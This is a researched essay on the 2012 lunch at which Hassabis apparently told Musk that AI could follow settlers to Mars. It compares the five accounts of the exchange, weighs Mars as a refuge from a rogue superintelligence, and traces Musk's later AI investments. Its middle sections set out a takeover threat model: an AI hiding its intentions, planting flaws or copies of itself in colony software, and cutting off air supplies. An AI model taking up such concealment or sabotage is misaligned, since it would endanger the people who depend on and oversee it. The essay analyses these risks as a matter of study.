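# Musk and Hassabis's 2012 Conversation at SpaceX About Mars as a Refuge from AI

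## What was said at SpaceX, and who says so

In 2012 Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, had lunch in his factory's canteen with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind. Musk described his plan to settle people on Mars as a way for humanity to outlive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis brought up artificial intelligence. In the best-known version, he pointed out that a superintelligent machine could go to Mars too. Five accounts of the exchange have appeared since 2017, and they differ on what Hassabis said and whether Musk had already thought of the danger.

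Hassabis and his partners founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An AGI need not be a superintelligence, which is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Either is rogue only if it pursues its own goals against human interests and resists attempts to stop it. The danger in the Mars story comes from an AI that is both superintelligent and rogue, with the skill to cross space and a motive for harming the people on Mars.

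### How the two men met

In 2012 SpaceX was ten years old, and Musk already spoke openly of Mars as the company's purpose. That May its Dragon capsule became the first commercial spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. DeepMind was two years old and had no product. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he trained as a neuroscientist, and in 2010 he and two colleagues sought funding to build AGI when few investors cared about AI.

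*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the rivalries behind the AI industry, traces the acquaintance to the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm put £1.4 million (then about $2.25 million) into DeepMind and became its first major backer. About two years later the firm, which had also invested in SpaceX, held a conference where Hassabis met Musk and secured a tour of the SpaceX headquarters. Afterwards the two had lunch in the cafeteria, beneath hanging rocket hulls. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), adapted for TIME from Isaacson's biography of Musk, dates the conference to 2012 and quotes Hassabis on the meeting: "Elon and I hit it off right away."

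Hassabis had practical reasons to impress Musk. He told the Times reporters that he had prepared for a year for his first meeting with Thiel, and that he planned to win him over with chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. By late 2012, according to *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about a recent history of DeepMind, Thiel had given up on investing further, partly because the company had become too expensive. Hassabis therefore had a strong incentive to say something memorable about his work at lunch with a rich man who believed he was saving civilisation. That makes a sharp remark about Mars more likely, but it also suggests the remark was partly a pitch.

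### The five accounts

The earliest account is in Maureen Dowd's *Vanity Fair* article of spring 2017, *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*. She writes that Musk called colonising other planets the most important project in the world, and Hassabis said it was the superintelligence he was working on. Musk replied that this was one of the reasons to settle Mars, since people would need a "bolt-hole" in case "AI goes rogue and turns on humanity", a phrase of Dowd's that Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017) reproduces. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there. Dowd adds that this did not calm Musk, although he thinks there are scenarios in which the AI would stay behind.

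In Isaacson's biography, published in September 2023, Musk isn't thinking about AI when the conversation begins. He explains that a Mars settlement might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list, because machines could surpass people and "perhaps even decide to dispose of us". Musk is silent for almost a minute, then decides that Hassabis might be right. Nobody in TIME's adaptation of the book mentions machines travelling to Mars.

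Three months later, Metz and colleagues published the version that reads most like a joke. In it, Musk says he plans to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis agrees that the plan will work unless superintelligent machines follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk is speechless, and the reporters explain that he "hadn't thought about that particular danger".

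Thiel told the story himself in June 2025, to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. The New Savanna blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) reproduces the passage. In what Thiel calls "the rough conversation", Hassabis says he is working on the most important project in the world, a superhuman AI. Musk replies that his own project is the most important one, turning humanity into an interplanetary species. Hassabis answers that his AI will be able to follow Musk to Mars, and Musk goes quiet. Thiel also offered a theory about how long the remark took to sink in, but it concerns Musk's later conduct more than the lunch.

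The most recent account comes from the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in March 2026. He told the story in an interview at the book's launch, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his version, Musk says his project is the most important in science, since people can go to Mars if anything goes wrong with Earth. Hassabis says that he is doing AI, and that if his AI wants to follow Musk to Mars, "it'll just build its own rocket and follow you". Musk says "oh". After a long silence, he says he wants to do AI too.

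| Account | Dangers Musk named | Who brought up AI | Would AI follow people to Mars? | Musk's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowd, 2017 | Rogue AI | Hassabis as his project, then Musk as a danger | Yes | Still anxious, but thinks AI might not follow |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | World war, asteroid strike, collapse of civilisation | Hassabis, as a danger | Not mentioned | Silent for almost a minute, then half persuaded |
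| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Overpopulation "and other dangers" | Hassabis, as a danger | Yes | Speechless |
| Thiel, June 2025 | None | Hassabis, as his project | Yes | Went quiet |
| Mallaby, 2026 | Anything that goes wrong with Earth | Hassabis, as his project | Yes, in a rocket of its own | "Oh", a long silence, then a wish to build AI |

### Where they agree and where they conflict

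In all five accounts, Musk makes the case for Mars and Hassabis brings up AI. Everyone except Isaacson includes the remark that AI would follow humans to Mars, and everyone except Dowd says Musk fell silent. Only Thiel says Hassabis started the exchange.

Isaacson's account leaves out a line that the others include, and the omission changes the meaning of the exchange. In Isaacson's telling, Musk lists disasters that a Mars colony would allow humanity to survive. If Hassabis only adds AI to the list, he gives Musk another reason to build the colony. If he says that the AI will follow people to Mars, he gives Musk a reason to doubt that the colony would help, at least against AI. Someone who read only the TIME adaptation could think that Hassabis had endorsed Mars as a refuge, where people could survive a catastrophe that destroys civilisation elsewhere and then carry on or rebuild.

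In Dowd's account, Musk already regards AI as a threat and has an answer to it, so Hassabis's remark is a rebuttal in an argument. Isaacson and the Times reporters instead describe Musk hearing of the danger for the first time. The versions could be combined, though nobody has told the story that way. Hassabis might have raised AI as a threat, Musk might have thought for a minute and concluded that Mars was then more urgent than ever, and Hassabis might have replied that the machines would follow. That sequence would fit Dowd and Isaacson, and a lunch is long enough for it. But it fits the other three accounts badly, because in those Musk falls silent only after Hassabis says the machines would follow.

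Thiel and Mallaby both describe Musk going quiet, but they don't make clear why. The idea may have been new to him, or Hassabis may have just found a flaw in a plan Musk had been describing with some pride. Only Isaacson and the Times reporters explain that Musk had not considered the danger. How much he already knew about AI risk matters a good deal for any claim that this lunch changed his mind.

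Accounts of the dangers Musk listed differ so much that his exact words are probably lost. Overpopulation is a surprising item, because when Isaacson visited him in the spring of 2023, Musk complained that human intelligence was levelling off because people were having too few children. He may have held a different view in 2012, or someone retelling the conversation before it reached the newspaper may have added a stock reason for leaving Earth. The asteroid and the world war fit better with the other things Musk told Isaacson about preserving human consciousness.

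### Who was in a position to know

Musk and Hassabis are the only people known to have heard the conversation. None of the five accounts draws on a recording or a note from the day, so everything in them comes, directly or through others, from Musk's or Hassabis's memory. Dowd published about five years after the lunch, Isaacson and the Times reporters eleven years after, Thiel thirteen, and Mallaby about fourteen.

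Hassabis appears to be the main source. Isaacson quotes him in the present tense on the factory visit, which indicates an interview. The Times reporters spoke with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. Their article quotes Hassabis on his courtship of Thiel but attributes the lunch to no one. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. If he supplied all three accounts, their agreement shows that he has told a fairly stable story for some years, but it is much weaker evidence of what happened than agreement among three separate witnesses would be. The story also flatters him, since he gets the last word and Musk is left speechless.

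Even so, Isaacson's version lacks the line most flattering to Hassabis. Isaacson also had long access to Musk, and his report that Musk "decided that Hassabis might be right" describes a thought that only Musk could have confirmed. In the same spring of 2023, Musk was talking to Isaacson about the time left to build a colony on Mars before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilisation on Earth. If Musk described the lunch with that outlook, Isaacson could easily have understood AI as just one more threat on the list. This is a guess, and Isaacson may equally have cut the remark for length or never heard it.

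Thiel's evidence is the easiest to overrate because he knew both men and his fund had brought them together, but no account places him at the lunch, and he does not claim to have been there. "Rough conversation" is a fair label for his secondhand paraphrase. His version is also close to Dowd's, which had been in print for eight years. In both, the two men compete over who has the most important project in the world, and the retort is the same. The interview doesn't establish whether he heard the story from Musk or Hassabis soon after the lunch or got it from the magazine. UnHerd (2025) was less precise still in its report on the interview, attributing Musk's supposed change of heart about Mars to the conversation without indicating that the conversation had taken place thirteen years earlier.

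Mallaby had the best access to Hassabis, but at the launch he was telling an anecdote to a live audience, and his version shortens the timeline. He places the lunch in the middle of the bidding for DeepMind and says it immediately led Musk to try to buy the company. Isaacson dates Musk's effort to stop Google from buying DeepMind to the end of 2013, more than a year after Musk and Hassabis met. No earlier version includes the rocket that the AI builds for itself. That detail may have come from Hassabis, or it may be a speaker's embellishment.

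Isaacson and the Times reporters appear to describe the same quarrel at a birthday party of Musk's in Napa Valley, but they date it differently. In both accounts, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of favouring his own species over intelligent machines. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013. Metz and colleagues, who had spoken with two of the guests, date it to July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party, which more than thirty people attended. If memories of an argument at a party that size can differ by two years, the order of remarks at a lunch for two deserves even less confidence.

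The two men had also fallen out before anyone published an account of the lunch. Musk turned against Hassabis in 2014, after DeepMind rejected his offer and accepted Google's. He began calling Hassabis an evil genius, partly because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game of that name. *Book review* takes this episode from Mallaby's book. Each man therefore had some reason to remember the lunch as the moment when he saw further than the other. Dowd's version presents Musk as farsighted and Hassabis as witty, which may mean that she heard from both.

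Hassabis probably did say that AI could follow people to Mars. Four of the five people who tell the story include the remark, among them the one who spent the longest with him, and it fits what he and his partners were thinking about at the time. Metz and colleagues report that all three founders of DeepMind had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who led an online community preoccupied with the dangers of AI, and that the founders believed they understood the risks of what they were building. The claim that Musk had never considered the danger is less well supported, because it depends on two accounts that may share a source and it contradicts the earliest account.

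Musk could settle some of this, but none of the five accounts quotes him describing the lunch. He has said more about Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 28 April 2026 he told a federal jury in Oakland that Page had called him a "specieist". He was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015. His closest comment on Hassabis's remark is an aside in Dowd's article that AI might not follow people to Mars in every scenario. There he disputes how far the remark holds but does not deny that Hassabis made it.

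## Would a Mars colony be safe from a rogue AI?

Hassabis's remark makes an argument that can be judged without knowing his exact words. Musk was describing Mars as a refuge. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, treats building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He sees no special case for a refuge unless all three hold.

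### What Mars would have to provide

To survive a disaster, people in a refuge need to be far from it and able to support themselves. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) adds that people should already be living there, since nobody knows when a catastrophe will come, and that they should be numerous enough to repopulate the world. The paper's gold standard is complete isolation from Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space.

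Mars's distance from Earth would protect a colony well against several kinds of disaster. Smoke from a nuclear war or dust from an asteroid strike would stay in Earth's atmosphere, existing nuclear missiles cannot reach another planet, and a crew carrying an infection would probably fall ill during the months of travel.

Supporting a population is far harder. A self-sustaining colony would survive if supply ships from Earth stopped for good. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, cites an estimate that such a colony would need at least 5,000 people to maintain its population long term. Musk thinks it would take a million people to "recreate the entire industrial base", according to Futurism's *In Order to Ensure Our Survival, We Must Become a Multi-Planetary Species*. His figure is more relevant to a refuge, because 5,000 settlers would still suffocate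 if an air pump broke and they couldn't make another. Nobody knows whether people can reliably have children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. If they can't, Gottlieb suggests, the settlers could use spinning stations in orbit.

The longest trial of a sealed habitat ran short of oxygen. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019), a joint essay by an advocate of space colonies and an advocate of shelters on Earth, describes Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona where eight people shut themselves in for two years starting in 1991. Oxygen in the air fell from 20.9% to 14.5% over 16 months because bacteria in the rich soil were consuming it. Crew members had trouble climbing stairs and doing basic arithmetic until support staff outside pumped in liquid oxygen, help that a Mars colony would not have.

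### Common-cause failure

A backup is useful only if it can survive whatever destroys the original. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both. For example, a hospital that keeps its emergency generator in the basement next to the main power supply can lose both to one flood. A Mars colony avoids this problem in the case of an asteroid, since one asteroid can't hit both planets, and mostly avoids it in the case of a nuclear war on Earth.

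The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the same distinction in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017). He said that spreading over many planets would basically remove the risks that strike each planet separately, but would do much less about anything that reaches all of them through "the same causal mechanism", such as a terrible ideology. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his later book *The Precipice*, where he calls the risk from unaligned AGI, meaning AGI without human values, "almost completely correlated" between planets.

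Suppose, using invented numbers, that Earth has a 10% chance of ruin and that the colony would then fall with probability q. The chance of losing both is 0.10 × q. For an asteroid, q might be 5%, which makes the chance of losing both 0.5%, a twentieth of the risk without a colony. For a hostile superintelligence, q might be 90%, which makes it 9%. If the colony still needs supply ships from Earth, q is close to 100% whatever ruins Earth, because the ships would stop.

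Ord put the risk from asteroids at about 0.0001% per century and the total risk to humanity this century at about one in six. AI worried him more than any other specific threat. If his estimates are even roughly right, asteroids, the danger Mars protects against best, make up almost none of the total risk.

### Mars as insurance against other disasters

Scholars disagree about how much Mars would help with wars and pandemics, which fall between asteroids and AI. Gottlieb was answering Ian Stoner, a philosopher who opposes colonising Mars because settlers would damage an object of scientific interest. Stoner argues that a colony would insure only against external threats such as asteroids, because people carry war and environmental destruction wherever they go. Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars too. He is right, since the colony fails as a backup only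 if both planets go to war at around the same time. He is less convincing on the odds of building the colony, because he doesn't base his 30% chance of success, which he considers conservative, on any calculation.

Even people who accept the insurance argument often think Mars is poor value. Ord called it "a mistake" to present other planets as the solution, and proposed bunkers on Earth instead. Crews would stay for two years in overlapping shifts, so that some people would always have been isolated for more than a year, long enough for any virus in circulation to be discovered before it could infect them. Nick D and Rob S cite Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars, compared with roughly $1 billion to build a shelter for 4,000 families on Earth. The advocate of space colonies conceded that shelters should come first. One advantage they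 found for Mars is that a government can easily lose interest in a bunker and close it, while bringing every colonist home would cost billions.

In Lux Capital's *Astronauts all lie*, Zach Weinersmith, who wrote *A City on Mars* with Kelly Weinersmith, agreed with an interviewer that a Mars colony probably wouldn't be a backup for a very long time. He also called the idea of making money by going to Mars "basically silly". A colony that earns nothing needs someone on Earth to keep paying for it.

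Phil Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney go further and argue that settling space could make extinction more likely. Torres, who draws that conclusion in an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Space colonization could be a really bad idea for humanity* (2018), expects scattered populations to grow into different species with different cultures, and then to fight. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Deudney comparing a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". In the example above, a war between Earth and Mars would raise both the 10% and q.

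In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies to Torres that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several. He thinks Torres takes problems that might arise between distant galaxies and applies them to a neighboring planet. His reply is persuasive for a single colony on Mars. An essay on Deudney's book in The Space Review points out that there is little evidence on either side, because nobody has experience of politics between settlements whose distance from each other keeps changing.

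These writers say little about AI, and they disagree. Beckstead puts "runaway AI" with alien invasion among the "overkill" disasters, in which a powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying any survivors. Nick D and Rob S claim that shelters on Earth could survive anything a space colony could, except rogue AI and a plague of self-replicating nanomachines. That implies that distance helps against AI, but they mention it only in passing.

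### Hassabis's objection, premise by premise

Hassabis needs three premises to get from a rogue superintelligence on Earth to the end of the colony:

1. The AI has a reason to reach the settlers or get rid of them.
2. It has a way of doing so.
3. The settlers cannot stop it.

The probability q is the product of the three premises' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. For q to reach 90%, each premise must be about 97% likely. If each is 80% likely, q is only 51%, and the chance of losing both planets falls from 10% to about 5%. Someone who finds every premise likely but not certain should therefore think the colony helps quite a lot. The argument for higher probabilities is that the AI has, by assumption, already ruined Earth, so it had some reason to harm people and was able to overcome billions of them.

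The easiest premise to doubt is that a rogue AI would have a motive to attack a Mars colony. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* thinks it very unlikely that every misaligned AI would want to hunt down tiny remnants of humanity. A later comment asks why an AI would bother to kill the isolated Sentinelese islanders. It then points out that an AI trying to turn all available resources into computing power would have a reason to kill them, which would also apply to a colony on Pluto.

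A colony's safety would depend a lot on why the AI attacked Earth. If it killed people because they might switch it off or build a rival, settlers with rockets and computers would still be a threat. This is a problem for Musk's plan, because the industry that makes a colony self-sustaining also makes it a more plausible rival. If the AI wanted raw material, Mars has plenty. The AI might use up the Moon first, but that would only delay the threat to Mars. If it destroyed people as a side effect of something it was doing on Earth, it may have no reason to leave.

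### Four routes to the settlers

A rogue AI on Earth could reach Mars fastest by radio. The Space Review puts Mars between 54.6 and 401 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. The AI could not steer a machine on Mars in real time, or have a normal conversation with a settler it hoped to manipulate. At the greatest distance, an attack that needed a thousand exchanges would take a month. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, counts the delay as an advantage because it limits the spread of dangerous information.

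The signal delay between Earth and Mars gives no protection against a program that settlers download and run, since a copy on Mars reacts as quickly as any other local program. Ćirković calls delays of minutes or hours "rather trivial" in a discussion of relations between settlements rather than AI, but the description also fits a software attack. Any warning from Earth would take as long to arrive as the attack.

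Settlers would probably rely on Earth for much of the software that runs their air, water and power systems, at least in the early decades. A superintelligence that hid its intentions could plant a flaw or a copy of itself in that software years before it turned on anyone, in which case switching off the radio afterwards would not protect the colony.

In Mallaby's version of the story, the AI reaches Mars by spacecraft, which is the slowest route. The trip takes at least six months, and the launch windows that need the least energy come every two years. An AI that had just missed one might take about two and a half years to arrive, which would give the settlers time to watch for it and prepare. However, an AI in control of Earth's factories could use more energy to launch outside a window, or it could wait for the next one. It would also have an easier job than Musk, because a probe with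 nobody aboard needs no air or food.

Finally, someone on Mars could build the rogue AI. Distance from Earth gives no protection in that case, and it makes the settlers' work harder for anyone on Earth to check. A colony short of workers would be tempted to use the most capable AI it could get. One commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues from this against settling space at all, because more colonies make it more likely that one of them creates something that threatens the rest.

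### Could the settlers stop it?

According to *Space settlement and the time of perils*, distance should favour the defender, as long as the settlers can see an attack coming. Ćirković also gives defenders an overwhelming advantage in wars between star systems, except in cases of "huge technological imbalance". A fight between a colony and a superintelligence would be one of those cases.

The colony would also be unusually easy to destroy. Mars has no breathable air, toxic dust on the ground and an average surface temperature of about -60°C, according to the blog post *Mars as a refuge for humanity?*. An attacker could kill the colonists by breaking their air supply, without invading. Long-range beam weapons, which Deudney fears, are probably a smaller worry. Another commenter on the forum post cites an estimate that lasers don't work beyond about one light-second against a target that can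 react, and Mars never comes closer to Earth than three light-minutes.

A rogue AI is also harder to outlast than an asteroid. Settlers could send people back to Earth once the worst effects of an impact had passed, but after an AI takeover the AI would still be there. The settlers couldn't return to rebuild and would have to survive on Mars indefinitely. Over time, even a small yearly risk adds up. If the colony had a 2% chance of falling each year, it would have an 87% chance of falling within a century.

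### Cases in which the AI would not follow

The best reply to Hassabis in this literature is that an AI sent by radio needs someone to receive it. *Space settlement and the time of perils* predicts that some groups would settle space to get away from Earth and would cut contact on purpose. Some messages would still get through, since even totalitarian states couldn't stop people from listening to foreign radio, but with enough settlements, only a few would have to stay cut off. In a reply to a comment, the author imagines ten settlements in the solar system. If a hostile AI had a 90% chance of destroying each one, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of it destroying all ten would be only about 35%.

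But Ord denies that the risks to different settlements are independent, and his position is stronger when the attacker is a single superintelligence, because a method that defeats one settlement will probably work on the next. Two other defences have been proposed, but neither suits Mars. The first is to give up modern technology, which settlers on Mars would need in order to breathe. The second is for settlers to protect themselves with a superintelligence of their own. This assumes that people know how to build one that doesn't go rogue, in which case they could have used that knowledge on Earth.

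*The goodness of being multi-planetary* makes a more modest defence. The post grants that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but argues that spreading out still gives people more time to respond, and that protection against disasters confined to one planet would be valuable anyway. This seems right, but it supports settling Mars in general rather than as a refuge from AI. The extra time helps against an AI only if the settlers can do something useful with it.

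Dowd reported that Musk thinks there are scenarios in which the AI would stay behind, but none of the accounts of the lunch describes one. He could have meant an AI that has no reason to go to Mars because it can achieve all its goals on Earth. He could also have meant an AI that eventually stops working because it wiped out the people who ran its power stations and chip factories before it could run them itself. A superintelligence would be unlikely to make that mistake, but a less capable system could.

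In a third reconstruction, people rather than a rogue AI cause the disaster, by using an AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone on Earth but never leaves the planet. Mars would be a very good refuge from this. Beckstead names a pandemic engineered to kill all humans as one of the few disasters that might leave a refuge's occupants as the only survivors, although he doubts that even this would happen. But Ord's bunkers are meant for the same danger and would be much cheaper.

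### The colony has to come first

All of this assumes that the colony can already support itself when the AI arrives. Gottlieb expects that to take decades, and Distillations, a history of science magazine, calls that estimate optimistic. Musk has suggested that a million people could be living on Mars by 2050 (Falk, 2025, *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future*), which would meet his own threshold. But launch windows come every two years, so only about a dozen remain before then, and ships would have to carry more than 80,000 people in each one, not counting births on Mars.

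If a superintelligence were built before that date, the colony would still depend on Earth, and the superintelligence could destroy it just by stopping the ships. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the colony is self-sustaining in time, and a 10% chance that a self-sustaining colony then survives a hostile superintelligence. The colony's overall chance of survival is then 3%, and the chance of losing both planets in the earlier example is 9.7%, only slightly lower than with no colony. Faster progress in AI might not improve these odds, because it could help to build the colony sooner but would also bring the danger sooner.

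A delay in building the colony matters much less for protection against asteroids than against AI. The chance of an asteroid strike is about the same in every century, so a colony that took two hundred years to become self-sustaining would still be useful for as long as it lasted. The danger from AI may be greatest around the time people first build a superintelligence, and a colony finished after that would be too late to help during that period.

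## Did the conversation cause Musk's fear of AI and his stake in DeepMind?

People retell the lunch mostly because of what Musk did afterwards. He bought a stake in DeepMind, tried to keep Google from buying the company, and in 2015 helped found OpenAI as a rival. The claim that Hassabis's remark caused all this can be read in several ways. One is that Hassabis gave Musk the idea that AI is dangerous, but that reading is false if Musk had worried about it before 2012. Another is that Hassabis made an old worry urgent, in which case Musk's behavior should have changed within weeks or months. A third is that the lunch led only to the investment. A dated share purchase would support that, but only a letter or a remark from the time could show why Musk bought the shares.

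### The stake in DeepMind

According to Isaacson, Musk promptly put $5 million into DeepMind so that he could monitor its work. Isaacson is the only source for the figure, and he gives neither a date nor the size of the stake. The $5 million is more than twice what Thiel and his firm first paid, and Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that their money had bought half the company. Metz and colleagues write only that Musk invested "soon" after the lunch, to be closer to the creation of the technology, and that he broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

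Musk may have invested in DeepMind within a few weeks after the lunch. Isaacson writes that Musk told Larry Page about DeepMind a few weeks after the conversation, and *Book review*, the LessWrong essay on Mallaby's history, describes Musk bragging to Page about his investment. Both accounts are secondhand, but if they refer to the same talk, Musk had already invested by then.

Musk told CNBC on 17 June 2014, five months after Google announced its purchase of DeepMind, that he had not invested for a return but because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on", as Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, reported the next day. He gave the same reason for backing Vicarious, another AI company. Fortune (2017) later accepted his explanation and wrote that worry about AI had driven him to invest in DeepMind. He no longer had DeepMind shares to promote when he gave the interview, which makes the explanation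 more believable. But he had also just lost the company to Google, and wanting to monitor AI sounds better as a motive than wanting to own DeepMind. His explanation supports Isaacson's account of the motive but does not connect it with the lunch.

Mallaby suggests a different motive. In a passage from his book quoted by The Ringer (2026), Musk decides Hassabis was right that AI might be "more consequential than spaceflight". In Isaacson's version, Musk decides Hassabis might be right about the danger. Mallaby's version would give Musk a reason to buy shares to take part in AI, rather than to keep watch on it as in Isaacson's. At the book launch, Mallaby attributed Musk's later attempt to buy the whole company to his "will to win". The $5 million investment fits either motive, and Musk may well have had both.

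Hassabis was trying to win investors. Mallaby said that when Thiel's partners asked where the product was, Hassabis would answer that he was working on the biggest invention in the history of humanity. A Substack essay also called *Book review* describes him spending half his time in California looking for money before the sale to Google, and singles out Musk as a backer with both a fortune and a sense of mission. The remark about Mars suited such a backer because it implied that Musk's life's work could fail unless somebody handled AI properly. Hassabis may have believed what he said. But if the warning was also a pitch, Musk's investment shows that the pitch worked, not necessarily that the argument frightened him.

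The lunch probably led to the investment. The two men shared a backer and might have done business anyway. But Musk needed some reason to break his rule, and in both accounts that mention the purchase, it came soon after the conversation.

### Was the danger new to him?

In October 2015, Musk told an audience at Stanford University that he had been thinking about AI since college, when he asked himself what was most likely to affect the future of humanity. He said he had come up with the internet, sustainable energy, life on more than one planet, genetics and AI. He thought work on the first three was almost certain to do good. He called genetics and AI "a little more dodgy" and compared them to a double-edged sword, according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future* (2015).

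If Musk remembered correctly, he had doubts about AI more than fifteen years before he met Hassabis. But he was speaking three years after the lunch and two months before OpenAI's launch, when he had already been warning the public about AI for over a year. He could easily have read his concerns at that time back into his student days. The same list in an interview from before 2012 would be much better evidence. "Dodgy" is also a mild word that suggests a technology people could misuse, not necessarily a machine that might wipe them out.

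Musk came closest to giving his own account of the lunch in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleges that he has "long recognized" the threat from AGI, and that his concerns mirrored earlier warnings by Stephen Hawking and by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems. He says he became "increasingly concerned" after discussing the greatest threats facing society with Hassabis, who stressed the dangers of AI. This wording suggests that Musk was already worried about AI before the lunch and became more worried afterwards.

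However, his lawyers appear to have worked from Isaacson's biography. The complaint puts quotation marks around words that Isaacson used to paraphrase Musk's side of an argument with Page. It also has a stray hyphen, in "artificial intelligence-systems", that appears in TIME's adaptation of the biography. The complaint is therefore weak as independent evidence about these years. The "long recognized" part does not come from the TIME adaptation, but it helped Musk's case to suggest that he had given money to OpenAI out of long-held conviction.

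Musk also had friends who could have told him about the danger of AI. Metz and colleagues report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Thiel's fund had also backed SpaceX. In the complaint, Musk repeats a published story that one of DeepMind's investors remarked, after a meeting with Hassabis, that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot Hassabis. Musk needed only one introduction to meet people who talked like this. But none of these accounts describes him discussing AI with them before 2012, so they show only that he had the opportunity.

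Hassabis is unlikely to have given Musk the general idea that AI could be dangerous. Films about machines turning on their makers had been popular for decades, and Musk cited *The Terminator* when CNBC asked him what he was afraid of. It is more plausible that he had not considered what such a machine would mean for Mars. The Times reporters described machines that follow people to Mars and destroy them there, then wrote that Musk had not thought about "that particular danger." They may have meant the pursuit rather than AI in general, which would make their account compatible with what Musk said at Stanford.

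By 2014 Musk certainly accepted that AI could follow people to Mars. When a CNBC presenter suggested escaping there, he replied that the AI "will chase us there pretty quickly". Dowd's article, in which Musk thought that an AI might stay behind, came out almost three years later.

### When the worry became urgent

The best evidence that the lunch changed Musk's behaviour is Isaacson's account of Musk's friendship with Page. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and Isaacson writes that after the lunch Musk raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night conversations. This is consistent with Hassabis having alarmed him, but Isaacson does not describe what the two friends talked about before 2012, so the size of the change is unclear.

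Musk's public statements suggest that he worked out what he feared only later. In the June 2014 interview, a presenter asked which dangers he could do something about, and he said, "I don't know." That August he recommended *Superintelligence*, Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book on what might happen once machines surpass people in general intelligence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* quotes his comment that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which argues that such machines could threaten human existence.

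By October he was using the vocabulary of researchers on AI risk. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) quotes him warning of a machine involved in "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improved version to do so again. He worried that its "utility function", the measure of what it is trying to achieve, might be harmful to humanity. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, reported other remarks in which he called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" and proposed national or international regulation. He had joined the centre's advisory board several months before.

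Bostrom's book cannot explain the DeepMind investment, because Musk had already invested and no longer held the stake when he recommended the book. But it may well explain the change in how he talked about AI. Television interviews encourage references to films, so the contrast between June and October may be a little exaggerated. Even so, if Hassabis had fully persuaded Musk in 2012, Musk would probably have had a better answer than "I don't know" two years later.

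When Musk testified at the OpenAI trial in April 2026, he credited Page rather than Hassabis. Roytburg reports him saying that his concerns had taken shape at a 2015 meeting with Page, and that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist". But Musk also described the underlying worry as an old one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he compared a machine that outgrows people to a very smart child, whose parents can teach it good values but cannot control it once it has grown up.

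This testimony also served Musk's case, since he was asking the jury to see OpenAI as a charity founded to protect the public from Google. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Still, Page could plausibly have alarmed him more than Hassabis did. Hassabis thought AI was dangerous and intended to build it carefully, whereas Page, by Isaacson's account, asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would only be the next stage of evolution.

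Isaacson places the two men's quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before Musk tried to keep DeepMind away from Google, so it would help explain that attempt. The Times reporters place it at the party in July 2015, after he had lost DeepMind, so it would help explain the founding of OpenAI. The complaint also gives 2013, but in the passage that closely follows Isaacson. Musk's testimony and the accounts of the two guests who spoke to the Times support 2015. That date is better supported, although the two friends argued about AI so often that they could easily have fought about it at both parties.

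### How Google came to buy DeepMind

LessWrong's *Book review* suggests that Musk played a "possibly important role" in Google's purchase of DeepMind by boasting to Page about his investment. Isaacson confirms that Musk told Page about the company, but the rest is inference from the order of events. Google's interest also has other explanations. Metz and colleagues say that Page wanted DeepMind after he saw its software teach itself to play Atari games, and Mallaby points to Page's father, an academic who had worked on early AI.

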